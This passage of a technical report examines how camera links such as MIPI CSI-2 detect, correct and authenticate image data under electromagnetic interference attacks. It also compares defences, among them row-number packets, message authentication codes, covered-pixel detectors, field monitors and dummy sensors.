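Error detection shows that a packet contains wrong bits. Error correction finds and corrects those bits. Authentication shows that the data came from the expected sensor and that nobody altered them on the way. CSI-2 on its own detects errors in the header and the pixel data of a row, corrects them only in the header, and has no authentication.

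### How the checks work

A row's header consists of an 8-bit identifier for the channel and type of data, a 16-bit count of the bytes that follow, and an 8-bit error-correcting code. According to Texas Instruments (2021), this code can repair one wrong bit and detect two. It is a Hamming code, in which each check bit records whether a group of header bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Every header bit belongs to a different combination of groups, so if one bit flips, the groups whose check bits no longer match show which one. If two flip, the mismatches don't correspond to any single bit, and the receiver can only report that the header is damaged.

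Each row of pixel data has a 16-bit checksum called a cyclic redundancy check (CRC). The sensor treats the row as a binary number and divides it by a fixed number using arithmetic without carries. It then sends the remainder after the pixels. In a small example with the divisor 1011, the data 1101 followed by three zeros leave a remainder of 001, so the sensor sends 1101001. The receiver divides all seven bits by the same divisor and gets a remainder of zero. If interference flips the second bit, the remainder is 111 and the packet fails the check.

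CSI-2 computes its checksum with a 17-bit divisor, which is enough to detect any one, two or three wrong bits in a row of 640 ten-bit pixels. If interference corrupts more of the row, the remainder is effectively random, so the errors have a one-in-65,536 chance of going undetected.

Suppose an attacker damages two rows in every frame, enough for one colour stripe, at 30 frames per second. The receiver then checks 60 damaged rows per second, and one passes every 65,536 / 60 = 1,092 seconds, or about 18 minutes. A 32-bit checksum makes such misses negligible, since with the same damage a bad row would pass about once in 2.3 years. Thanigasalam (2025) lists a checksum of this length among the additions for carrying CSI-2 over A-PHY, the long-distance car link described earlier.

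### The harm comes after the check

In the stripe attack, the checksum detects the damaged rows, so a stronger one would not help. The harm comes from the receiver closing the gaps those rows leave. In the earlier example, a 480-row frame loses rows 100, 161, 300 and 341, which make up less than 1 per cent of the picture. When the receiver closes the gaps, it moves 376 intact rows and gives 100 of them the wrong colours.

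Jiang and colleagues therefore urged manufacturers to follow the error handling recommended by the MIPI Alliance's Camera Working Group. They probably meant "CSI-2 Recommended Receiver Error Behavior", an annex to the CSI-2 specification. In version 2.1, from 2018, the annex has separate parts on errors in the electrical layer, in packets and in protocol decoding. The MIPI Alliance labels it "informative", so a receiver can conform to the standard without following it. Jiang and colleagues do not show that any of their eight cameras departed from the advice, and they did not test a receiver that followed it, so its value against the attack is unproven.

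They also reported the vulnerability to the Alliance and the manufacturers. The Alliance has since released two versions of CSI-2, in 2024 and 2025. Row-number packets, the feature most useful against this attack, are optional in both. The Alliance presented the design of its new security specifications in January 2023, seven months before *GlitchHiker* appeared, so they are not a response to the paper.

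### Other ways to treat a damaged row

A receiver or the software behind it can respond in several ways, which involve different compromises between a safe picture and an available one.

| Response | Safety | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Close the gap | False colours and positions, without warning | Pictures continue |
| Keep the row's place and mark it missing | Small objects may disappear, but the software can tell where | Pictures continue |
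| Fill the row from neighbours of the same colour | Estimated content looks real unless marked | Pictures continue |
| Reject the frame | No false picture, but no current one either | One wrong bit can cost a frame |
| Report the error count to the model | Depends on how the software uses it | Pictures continue |

To keep each row in its place, the receiver only has to move its write pointer forward after a failed packet, as it does after a good one. It can keep the damaged pixels or replace them with a marker value. Keeping them is better when only a few bits are wrong, but the checksum does not show how many are. If the receiver also clears the buffer before each frame, rows from an earlier frame cannot reappear. For 640-by-480 raw video, clearing the buffer means writing 11.5 megabytes per second, a small load for a modern processor.

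This remedy fails if interference hides the start of a packet, because the receiver then has no failed row to count. Row numbers solve that problem, and CSI-2's optional line-start and line-end packets can carry them. If the numbers jump from 100 to 103, the receiver can leave two rows empty and write row 103 at the correct address. Microchip's receiver already reports an incorrect line sequence and any mismatch between line starts and line ends.

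The two packets add eight bytes to a row packet of 806 bytes, or 1 per cent, plus the pauses between packets. But the sensor must support them, and it may set the row number to zero, in which case they mark a row without identifying it. A receiver without row numbers could instead measure the time between rows. Sensors send rows at regular intervals, so an interval twice the usual length suggests that one row is missing.

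Once the gap is in the right place, software can fill it. In a Bayer grid, the nearest rows with the same filters as row 100 are rows 98 and 102. If the blue pixels in one column read 60 in row 98 and 100 in row 102, the estimate for row 100 is their average, 80. Copying row 99 would put green readings in blue positions and red readings in green positions, which would repeat the colour error in that row.

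Filling in missing rows works well for a single row but badly for a long gap. If a burst destroys 40 adjacent rows, interpolation spreads the colours above and below across the gap, and a distant pedestrian 40 rows high can vanish, leaving what may look like an empty road. Software that fills rows should therefore also report which rows it filled, so that a later stage can treat that part of the scene as unknown rather than empty.

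Rejecting damaged frames makes the camera easy to block. At an error rate of one bit in a million, a 640-by-480 frame has three wrong bits on average, so a receiver that rejects every damaged frame would discard about 95 per cent of them. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels 7 metres during half a second without a picture. Losing the picture may still be safer than acting on a false one, provided the vehicle has other sensors or can slow down.

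The effect of an error also depends on how the receiver resumes afterwards. Texas Instruments (2022), a guide to the company's vision processors, describes a reset after an uncorrectable header error that lets the stream restart at the next frame. A receiver chip for the company's FPD-Link can instead withhold video until it has received a set number of valid frames (Texas Instruments, 2017). If that number were four, an attacker could block the video indefinitely by damaging every fifth frame. The chip can also cut a frame short when it detects an error, which avoids a stripe but loses everything below that point.

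Error reports let the system choose among these responses case by case. The receiver in AMD's *MIPI CSI-2 Receiver Subsystem Product Guide* (2022) sets a flag at the end of any frame whose pixel data contained errors. The flag is the same for one bad row as for 200, so a count or a list of bad rows is more useful. According to the 2026 edition of AMD's guide, the receiver can also pass on the sensor's original check codes so that later stages can repeat the check. Linux has a standard flag for a video buffer whose contents may be corrupt, so the Raspberry Pi driver could warn applications without a new interface.

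A sensible policy for a safety system would keep every row in place, mark the missing ones, and reject a frame only when too much of it is missing or the gap covers an important area. None of the attack studies changed a receiver's policy and repeated the attack, so the benefit to a detector is still inferred from how the stripes form.

### Repairing the data

Forward error correction adds enough redundant data for the receiver to repair errors without contacting the sender. The header code does this for 32 bits, and other codes can protect a whole row. In a Reed–Solomon code, 2*t* check bytes let the receiver repair any *t* wrong bytes in a block. Suppose the sensor divided an 800-byte row into four blocks of 200 bytes and added 16 check bytes to each. This would add 8 per cent more data and let the receiver repair eight wrong bytes per block. At an error rate of one bit in 10,000, almost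 half of all rows now arrive damaged, and the receiver could repair practically all of them.

This code still could not repair a burst that garbled 100 consecutive bytes. The sensor could spread each block over many rows, so that a burst damaged only a few bytes of each block. But the receiver would then have to wait for all those rows before repairing any of them. Spreading a block over 48 rows would delay the picture by about 3 milliseconds in the earlier example.

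ASA Motion Link, a standard link for car cameras, uses forward error correction. A-PHY uses retransmission, in which the sender keeps a copy of each packet and resends it if the original arrives damaged. According to MIPI Alliance's *A Deep Dive into MIPI A-PHY and its Benefits for Automotive*, A-PHY packets have checksums in the header and footer, and an 8-bit counter that jumps when a packet is lost. The counter repeats every 256 packets, so losing exactly 256 in a row would leave no jump, but a separate timer detects a complete loss of communication.

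Retransmission has to be fast enough for live video. At its highest speed, the first version of A-PHY adds at most 6 microseconds of delay. This leaves time to recover from a brief disturbance, but longer interference can also damage the retransmitted copy. The bursts in the main *GlitchHiker* tests lasted many times longer than 6 microseconds, so retransmission alone would not have outlasted them.

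A-PHY has two versions with different protection. The target of one bad packet in 10¹⁹ mentioned earlier applies only to Profile 2. For Profile 1, the cheaper version, the MIPI Alliance's *A PHY The Cornerstone of the MIPI Automotive System Solution* (2020) gives a target of fewer than one wrong bit in 10¹², which at 2 gigabits per second allows an error about every eight minutes.

CSI-2 over D-PHY has no retransmission. The sensor sends each row once, in a packet that Thanigasalam (2023) calls a "best effort carrier". The high-speed wires normally carry data in one direction only, so a request to resend would have to use the slower control bus. The MIPI Alliance requires this bus to support 400 kilobits per second in every version of CSI-2. At that speed, a four-byte request would take at least 90 microseconds, longer than a row in the 480-row example. The sensor would therefore need memory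 for several rows, and both chips would need a protocol that CSI-2 does not define.

A link that repairs its own errors cannot repair damage that occurred before the data entered it. Many car cameras send CSI-2 data over a short connection to a serialiser, the chip that drives the long cable. If the serialiser accepted a damaged row and calculated new check codes for it, the row would pass every later check. Texas Instruments (2021) describes a serialiser that can avoid this because it checks the CSI-2 checksum on arrival, records any error, and can forward the error status to the chip at the other end.

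### Proving where the data came from

A checksum offers little protection against someone who can choose which bits to change, because calculating it requires no secret. In the small example above, an attacker could flip the first data bit and the first and third check bits, turning 1101001 into 0101100, which also leaves a remainder of zero. A wired attacker could do the same with CSI-2's longer checksum, altering pixels and correcting the checksum to match. An attacker using radio interference has far too little control over individual bits to do this reliably.

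With a message authentication code (MAC), the sensor combines a secret key with the pixel data to calculate a short tag, and the receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. An attacker who changes the picture without knowing the key cannot calculate the matching tag. With a 128-bit tag, a random guess succeeds once in about 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. The protected data must also include a counter or similar value that changes with every frame. Otherwise, an attacker could record the sensor's video of an empty road and replay it later with valid tags.

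MIPI Alliance's *MIPI Camera Security Framework* adds MACs to CSI-2. It is mainly for vehicles and protects the data from the sensor chip to the processor, including across any serialisers and other chips between them. Manufacturers choose between two sets of algorithms. One uses AES-CMAC to calculate the tags and suits sensors with limited hardware. The other uses the faster AES-GMAC and can also encrypt the picture. Encrypting the picture inside the sensor would defeat the eavesdropping described earlier, because the cable would leak only encrypted data.

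The manufacturer also decides how often the sensor sends a tag:

- **One tag per frame** adds only 16 bytes if the tag has 128 bits. But a single wrong bit anywhere makes the whole frame fail, and the receiver cannot tell which row is at fault. It must also wait for the end of the frame, 33 milliseconds at 30 frames per second, or start processing unverified rows.
- **One tag per message** lets the receiver verify each row separately if each message is a row. The tags for 480 rows take up 7,680 bytes, or 2 per cent of the frame. At an error rate of one bit in a million, more than 99 per cent of rows would pass, compared with about 5 per cent of frames under the other method.

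Authentication tags for each row would therefore work better with a receiver that marks or fills missing rows. Such a receiver could authenticate the rest of the picture and treat only the failed rows as unreliable.

MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSE* describes Camera Service Extensions (CSE), a companion specification that distinguishes malicious changes from ordinary faults. Its safety functions are a checksum, a frame counter and a timer, and its security functions are authentication and encryption. The sensor applies the security functions first, then adds the safety functions as an outer layer. If data fail the checksum, the cause is probably a transmission error. If they pass it but fail the message authentication code (MAC) check, someone may have altered them and recalculated the checksum.

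A camera that supports the MIPI Alliance's framework may still send unauthenticated images, because the framework allows the level of protection to change from frame to frame. At partial levels, the tags cover only some of the data, and at the lowest level, the image has no integrity protection. A buyer would need to know which level the camera uses while the car is being driven.

### Current status of the specifications

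The framework has four parts. MIPI Alliance's *Current Specifications* gives these versions and dates:

| Specification | Purpose | Version | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera Service Extensions | Protects image data | 2.0 | April 2024 |
| Camera Security | Authenticates components and sets up secure sessions | 1.0 | August 2024 |
| Camera Security Profiles | Defines common settings so that products work together | 1.0 | August 2024 |
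| Command and Control Interface Service Extensions | Protects commands sent to the sensor | 1.0 | November 2025 |

The MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security* announced version 1.1 of Camera Security and its Profiles for mid-2026. The update would let cameras start faster by halving the number of exchanges needed to set up a secure video stream. Related updates to the image-data specification were to follow later in the year. The list of current specifications, which includes entries from September 2026, still gives version 1.0 for both documents.

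*Securing Camera Data* (Neustadter and Kalra, 2026) describes a commercial Synopsys design that adds CSE 2.0 security to a chip, so chip designers can already buy the technology. This is evidence of industry interest but not of use in finished cameras. Only Alliance members can get the specifications, which makes it hard for outside researchers to examine them or test whether a product follows them.

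### What authentication cannot fix

*Overview of security problems for CMOS Image Sensors for Automotive* (Ideguchi, 2025), a presentation from Japan's AIST research institute, lists seven threats to car cameras. Its example of image tampering is a wired attack like those by Oyama and colleagues, and it assumes that the image data have no MAC or signature. The MIPI framework adds this missing authentication but helps much less with some of the other threats.

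| Threat in the AIST list | What the MIPI framework can do |
|---|---|
| Altered image data | Expose changes made after the sensor calculates the tag |
| Disclosed image data | Prevent it, if the manufacturer turns on encryption |
| Loss of image data | Reveal the loss, but not restore the data |
| Manipulated incoming light | Nothing, because the tag is valid |
| Altered commands to the sensor | Expose them, if the control bus is protected |
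| Counterfeit sensor | Reject a sensor that cannot prove its identity |
| Altered configuration | Expose changes sent over a protected control bus, but not those made inside the sensor |

Radio interference on the camera link alters image data, and the altered data is usually lost because the damaged rows fail their checks. The ordinary checksum already detects nearly all of these rows, so a message authentication code (MAC) adds little protection against this attack. A MAC could even make the camera easier to block, because if each frame has one tag and the receiver rejects every frame that fails, the attacker needs to corrupt only one bit per frame. The system therefore still needs a safe way to operate without the camera.

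A MAC does help indirectly against the stripe attack. If the tag covers a whole frame, and the receiver drops some rows and closes the gaps, the assembled picture no longer matches the tag. A processor that checks the tag against the final contents of the buffer would therefore reject a striped or mixed frame, even if the receiver had failed to report the missing rows. Checking the packets as they arrive would not catch the change.

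As with manipulated light, the tag is still valid if interference changes the pixel voltages inside the sensor. A manufacturer can move the tag calculation closer to the converter, which leaves fewer digital circuits unprotected, but cannot move it ahead of the converter because the calculation needs digital values.

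## Detecting an attack as it happens

A system can detect interference that changes pixel voltages inside the sensor only by examining the pixel values or measuring the electromagnetic field around the camera.

Most pixel values are poor evidence of an attack, because their correct values are unknown. A reading of 460 may come from a bright patch of wall, or from a darker patch with interference added. Passing clouds, headlights and moving objects also change the values from frame to frame. Pixels in a dark part of the scene would be more useful, since they should read close to zero, but many pictures have no dark part. Optically black pixels are dark in every picture, so Zhang and colleagues use them to detect attacks.

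### How the threshold works

Without an attack, the reading K of a covered pixel consists only of noise. Let N(x) be the probability that the noise is no higher than x. The detector raises an alarm when K exceeds a threshold θ, which the designer sets so that clean readings rarely cross it:

N(θ) = 1 − ε

Here ε is the false-alarm rate the designer accepts for each reading. The paper prints ε in place of 1 − ε, presumably by mistake, since using ε would put the threshold below nearly all clean readings. ε must be very small because each frame has many rows. It can be at most about one in 190,000 if false alarms are to stay below 1 per cent of frames with 1,944 rows.

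Suppose interference raises a covered reading by δ. The reading is now n + δ, where n is the noise, and it escapes detection if n + δ ≤ θ. That is the same as n ≤ θ − δ, which has probability N(θ − δ). If the attacker has to alter r rows, and the noise in each row is independent, the probability of escaping in all of them is

N(θ − δ)^r

The next table assumes normally distributed noise with an average of 16 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and a threshold of 22.

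| Rise in the covered reading (δ) | Chance of escaping, 1 row | 10 rows | 100 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 99.9% | 99% | 87% |
| 3 | 98% | 79% | 10% |
| 4.5 | 84% | 18% | 3 in 100 million |
| 6 | 50% | 0.1% | practically zero |

A strong signal has almost no chance of escaping. A weak one may pass unnoticed, but it also does less harm to the picture.

The assumption of independent rows matters most for moderate signals. For example, a fluctuation in the sensor's power supply can raise or lower the noise in many rows at once. If the noise were identical in every row, an attacker who raised the readings by 3 would escape detection 98 per cent of the time, even across 100 rows.

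The formula also assumes that interference raises the covered pixels' readings. If interference lowers them, they move away from the threshold. The drop is also limited, since a covered pixel that normally reads 16 can fall by at most 16, while a bright pixel in the same row may fall by 60.

### Results on four sensors

On the bench described earlier, with the antenna at most 20 centimetres away, attacks raised the average standard deviation of the covered pixels from 1.5 to 40.4, and the average of each image's highest covered-pixel value from 50.5 to 679.8. The median rose only from 16.1 to 18.3, so the interference changed some pixels a lot and most very little. This explains why the standard deviation and the maximum revealed attacks better than the mean or median.

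Zhang and colleagues rate the detector by its area under the curve (AUC) and its equal error rate. Lowering a detector's threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms. The curve plots the share of attacked frames the detector catches against the share of clean frames it falsely flags, across all thresholds. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked frame scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The equal error rate is the detector's error rate at the threshold where it misses the same share of attacked frames as it falsely flags of clean ones.

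| Sensor | Covered columns | Threshold (standard deviation) | AUC | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OV5647 | 16 | 3.03 | 0.996 | 2.7% |
| IMX219 | 16 | 4.60 | 0.980 | 4.2% |
| IMX708 | 4 | 5.83 | 0.992 | 0.9% |
| IMX378 | 4 | 4.73 | 0.991 | 1.2% |

For these results, the detector compared the standard deviation of all the covered pixels in a frame with a threshold. The escape formula applies to individual readings, so it does not describe this version. The standard deviation reacts to lowered values as well as raised ones, and it should also reveal faint bands. If the covered pixels respond as strongly as the rest, a band pattern on the OV5647 would cross the threshold once it moved the readings up and down by about 4 levels out of 1,023. This includes bands like the rainbow artefacts that Zhang and colleagues trace to the sensor's analogue side.

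The researchers tested each threshold on the same images they used to choose it, so the error rates are probably somewhat too low. Cooling the sensor to 14 °C or heating it to 50 °C hardly changed the clean readings, but the researchers did not vary the camera's amplification. A camera that doubles its amplification at night also doubles much of its noise, which could raise the standard deviation from 1.5 to about 3, just below the OV5647's threshold. Software could adjust the threshold to match, but the researchers did not test this.

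The method needs few pixels and little computation. On the OV5647, a single covered column gave an AUC of 0.958. With 16 columns, checking a random 1 per cent of the rows gave an AUC of 0.974, although the equal error rate rose to 8.4 per cent. A Raspberry Pi took 0.135 milliseconds per frame, or 0.4 per cent of the time between frames at 30 frames per second.

### A threshold below the clean maximum

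Another version of the test used 16 columns of the OV5647 and compared raw values with a threshold of 21.69. Zhang and colleagues write that any higher value marks the frame as attacked, and they report an equal error rate of 2.5 per cent. But the highest value in their clean images averaged 50.5, so this rule seems to flag almost every clean frame.

One explanation is that the two figures come from different areas of the chip. The average of 50.5 comes from images in which every pixel was covered, about five million on the OV5647, while 16 columns contain only 31,104. A few unusually noisy pixels elsewhere on the chip could account for the high maximum. With normally distributed noise of average strength, the threshold would still flag about 83 per cent of clean frames. But if the noise in those columns were a fifth weaker, the threshold would flag only about 2 per cent, which fits the reported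 error rate.

The detector may instead have averaged the 16 pixels in each row. If 15 of them had a value of 15.9, the sixteenth would have to exceed 108 to bring the row's average above 21.69. No clean pixel in the study exceeded 100, so this explanation fits too. The paper does not specify which explanation is right. A manufacturer that copied the 21.69 threshold and applied it to every pixel in a larger covered area could get constant false alarms.

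### Errors that repeat from frame to frame

At an equal error rate of 2.7 per cent, the detector misses 27 attacked frames in 1,000. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an attack would go undetected for a full second, or 30 frames, with a probability of 0.027³⁰, about 10⁻⁴⁷. This assumes that the detector's misses are independent from frame to frame.

Frames in the same attack are unlikely to be independent. In the study, the strength of the disturbance depended on frequency, antenna angle and cable length, which may all stay the same throughout an attack. If the misses came from particular combinations of these conditions, a signal that escaped detection in one frame would also escape in the next 29, and the chance of escaping for a full second would be 2.7 per cent. The true figure lies between that and the figure for independent frames, and the published error rates are not enough to narrow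 it down. An attacker who practises on an identical camera could also look for conditions in which the signal goes undetected. Some of the misses may be harmless, however, because at 20 centimetres the signal affected neither the picture nor the covered pixels.

The same problem affects false alarms. At 30 frames per second, a false-alarm rate of 2.7 per cent means about 2,900 false alarms per hour. Zhang and colleagues suggest filtering them, for instance by a majority vote over several frames. Requiring three alarms in a row would leave about two false alarms per hour if errors were independent. But voting does not help if a faulty pixel reads too high in every frame, because it triggers the alarm every time.

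### Hand-masked pixels and missing rows

Most commercial sensors do not give users access to their optically black pixels, so Zhang and colleagues covered ordinary pixels with opaque material and used their raw values. They argue that this substitution is reasonable because the two kinds of pixel are identical apart from the cover. But factory-covered pixels usually sit at the edge of the chip, where interference may be stronger or weaker, and some sensors correct the black level before sending the data. Testing the factory-covered pixels would need the manufacturer's help.

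Dropped rows leave a more serious gap in detection. When the receiver discards a damaged row, it also discards that row's covered pixels, so the detector can check only the surviving rows, which may be clean. A single wrong bit is enough to lose a row, and in a row of 2,592 ordinary and 16 covered pixels, the chance that the wrong bit falls in a covered pixel is only 0.6 per cent.

The method worked in bench tests because the interference also disturbed rows that were not lost. The default signal lasted the whole frame, and even the shortest lasted 6.7 milliseconds, a fifth of a frame. Jiang and colleagues produced stripes with bursts less than a hundredth as long. Two such bursts could remove two rows and leave a colour stripe between them, while the covered pixels in the remaining rows gave normal readings.

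Zhang and colleagues offer a partial solution to detecting an attack as it happens. Exposure and readout overlap, so a signal that hits one row during transmission also reaches the next row while that row is still being exposed. This helps only if enough energy enters the sensor as well as the cable. Repeating the test with very short bursts would show whether it does.

Counting checksum errors fills this gap, because each damaged row fails its check even if the receiver discards it. Covered pixels can reveal analogue interference that causes no checksum errors. A camera that used both methods would have few blind spots.

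### Looking for damage in the picture

Jiang and colleagues tested a detector that doesn't need covered pixels. It converts two images to the CIE Lab colour space and calculates the colour difference between them. CIE Lab describes each colour by its lightness and its position on a red–green and a blue–yellow axis, and distances in this space roughly match the differences people see.

The test used six groups of images, each with 30 normal and 30 attacked images. In the fourth group, the difference averaged 1.12 for normal images and reached 3.97 for attacked ones. Comparing an average with a maximum exaggerates the gap. Attacks sometimes lowered the value, which an upper threshold would miss. Jiang and colleagues do not give a threshold, a false-alarm rate or a miss rate.

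The method suits a fixed camera better than one in a car. A bus that fills half the frame changes the colours as much as a wide stripe does. Averaging over the whole picture may also hide a narrow stripe. A stripe that covers 2 per cent of the picture and changes the colours there by 40 units raises the average by only 0.8.

A learned classifier can detect an attack from the shape of the damage instead of its average colour. Zhang and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, and a convolutional neural network on 100-row slices of 90 street scenes. The network made no errors on covered or scene pixels, and the random forest was right at least 99.5 per cent of the time on scene pixels.

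These near-perfect scores do not show how well the classifiers would work in new places. Each scene supplied 100 slices, and the researchers do not say whether they kept slices from the same scene together when they split the data. If they did not, the training and test data contained parts of the same pictures. The test also left out the mildest damage, because every attacked picture had caused at least one object detector to make a mistake. The researchers warn that unfamiliar scenes could cause false alarms and that a classifier for scene pixels would need much more varied training data. Their network took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per frame, which is too slow for live video at 30 frames per second.

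### Taking dark frames at random

Köhler and colleagues propose creating a dark reference on demand by having the camera take one frame with the shortest possible exposure at unpredictable moments. Little light reaches the sensor, so any pattern in the frame probably comes from interference. Software can do this on an existing camera if it controls the exposure time.

Each check makes one frame unusable. If the camera checks one frame in 30, chosen at random, it loses about 3 per cent of its video, and an attack lasting half a second still has a 60 per cent chance of falling between checks. In bright sunlight, even the shortest exposure may record part of the scene, and in some sensors ordinary noise could set off the alarm.

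Köhler and colleagues designed the check for CCD cameras, where interference adds brightness, but did not test it. It would work poorly against row drops, which move rows or exchange their colours. Every pixel in a black frame is close to zero, so these changes would have almost no effect on it.

### Measuring the field

A field monitor is a separate device that measures radio energy near the equipment it protects. Engineers developed most of them for data centres, control rooms and other infrastructure, but some of the results also apply to cameras.

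Dawson, Flintoft and colleagues describe a small battery-powered monitor in *A Cost-Efficient System for Detecting an Intentional Electromagnetic Interference (IEMI) Attack* (2014). They expect industrial equipment to withstand at least 10 volts per metre, so the alarm level should be above that. Their circuit draws about 2 milliamps, compared with around 100 for commercial detectors that cover a similar range. They calculate that a larger antenna surface lowers the weakest detectable field from 178 to 2.5 volts per metre. *IEMI Detection Systems* (2015) reports a later version that detects fields from 2 volts per metre upward, and a design for a related detector that measures interference on wires.

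More expensive monitors also identify the signal. *HPEM detection system FORDES*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer INT, describes a device that measures a signal's frequency and strength and records how its strength changes within nanoseconds. The device can run on a battery for more than ten hours. Its developers aimed to make it much smaller than laboratory instruments, at about a tenth of the price, and they are adapting it for a military vehicle.

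These devices could miss the attacks on cameras for several reasons:

- **Distance.** If the field is 200 volts per metre at 5 centimetres from a small antenna and falls with the cube of the distance, it is only 0.2 at 50 centimetres. A monitor there would not react.
- **Frequency.** The monitor in Ribière-Tharaud, Albuisson and colleagues (2018), in *Affordable IEMI detection system for critical infrastructure protection*, covers 0.1 to 8 gigahertz. The signals in the study of covered pixels ranged from 25 to 100 MHz, almost entirely below that band.
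- **Type of field.** The monitors measure electric fields, while the loop in the facial-recognition study produced a mainly magnetic one.

Placing the monitor inside the camera's casing solves the distance problem but makes false alarms more likely. A phone transmitting at 0.2 watts produces a field of roughly 25 volts per metre at 10 centimetres, well above an alarm level of 10 volts per metre. Dawson and colleagues recommend keeping detectors away from phones, but this is impractical in a car and impossible when the camera is part of a phone.

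A simpler option is a reference conductor, an extra wire beside the camera cable, with a circuit that measures the voltage it picks up. The wire lies in almost the same field as the data wires, so it should react to whatever reaches them, including low-frequency and magnetic fields. However, the circuit has to reject signals that leak from the data wires, and the wire does not detect interference that enters the sensor by another route. None of the camera studies tested a reference conductor.

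Field measurements also cannot show whether the picture is damaged. A well-shielded camera may work normally in a field that triggers the alarm, and an unshielded one may fail in a field too weak to trigger it.

### Duplicate sensors

A dummy sensor has the same circuit as the real one but does not respond to what the real one measures. Tu, Tida and colleagues, in *Transduction Shield*, built such pairs for pressure sensors and microphones. Any change in the dummy's output has to come from interference, so it can serve both to detect the attack and to correct the reading:

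corrected reading = real reading − (dummy reading − dummy's normal reading)

Suppose a sensor should read 3 volts, and interference adds 2 volts to both the sensor circuit and the dummy circuit. The dummy normally reads 0.5 volts and now reads 2.5, so the interference is 2 volts. Subtracting this from the sensor's false reading of 5 volts gives the correct 3.

In tests with an antenna 1 metre away, the correction reduced a pressure sensor's largest error from 10.39 to 1.07 volts. With a microphone, it recovered a spoken command that interference had drowned out, and speech-recognition software then recognised it. Some error remained, probably because the two circuits did not match exactly. The correction also worked less well when strong interference pushed the dummy to the limit of its range.

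Building a dummy for an image sensor is much harder. According to Köhler and colleagues, it would almost certainly double the sensor's size and price. Zhang and colleagues add that small differences between the two chips could cause false alarms and missed attacks. Covered pixels apply the same idea more cheaply, because they are on the same chip as the pixels they protect.

A complete second camera gives the system another view of the scene. Köhler and colleagues recommend using a different sensor model for it, which is less likely to react to the same frequency. The attacker can still target both cameras, and Tu and colleagues point out that a system whose sensors disagree may be unable to determine which is correct. At the short ranges shown so far, one small transmitter would have trouble reaching two cameras a metre apart. Cameras that far apart would have different views, so the software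 would have to compare the objects they detect instead of individual pixels.

| Method | Hardware and cost | Cooperation needed | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered pixels | None; very little computing | Sensor maker | Short bursts that only drop rows |
| Colour difference | None; little computing | None | Moving scenes, narrow stripes |
| Classifier on scene pixels | Possibly a faster processor | None | Scenes unlike the training data |
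| Random dark frames | None; some lost video | None, if software controls exposure | Row drops, attacks between checks |
| Field monitor | Antenna and detector | None | Weak, low-frequency or magnetic fields |
| Reference conductor | Wire and measuring circuit | Camera maker | Interference that enters elsewhere |
| Dummy sensor | About twice the sensor cost | Sensor maker | Differences between the two circuits |
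| Second camera | Another camera | None | Attacks on both cameras |

The sensor maker could either build the covered-pixel check into the camera's firmware or release the covered pixels' readings to other developers. Zhang and colleagues write that a leading sensor manufacturer and a vendor in Asia confirmed that this is feasible, but they name neither. They also warn that the method may not work on CCD sensors, where interference can alter single pixels without affecting the covered ones.

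### What to do after an alarm

In a few cases, the covered pixels might help repair a picture as well as detect an attack. If interference adds 60 to every pixel in a CMOS row, the covered pixels read 76 instead of 16, and software can subtract 60 from the whole row. This correction would work only if the interference affected all columns equally and no pixel reached its maximum value. It cannot recover lost rows, and none of the studies tested it on an attacked picture.

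Usually, the system has to work without the damaged frame. A tracker can predict a person's movement from earlier frames and skip its update, so that false colours do not enter its record of that person. This is reasonable for only a few frames. If the alarm continues, a car should rely on other sensors, slow down or hand control to the driver. A robot arm can usually stop, and a door terminal can refuse to unlock by face and ask for a card.

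Waiting for several alarms reduces false responses but delays real ones. A system can avoid much of this trade-off by responding in stages. A car, for example, might ignore one suspicious frame, slow down after three alarms in a row, and stop only when a second detector also raises an alarm. An attacker could still set off the alarm to stop a car or disable a security camera, so the response has to be safe even when someone triggers it repeatedly.

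The system should also record each alarm with its time and the raw readings. Dawson and colleagues note that operators may blame an attack on faulty hardware or software and spend much time and money looking for the fault. For a camera, checksum errors alone could mean a loose connector. If the covered pixels and a reference conductor also reacted at the same moment, interference would be more likely.
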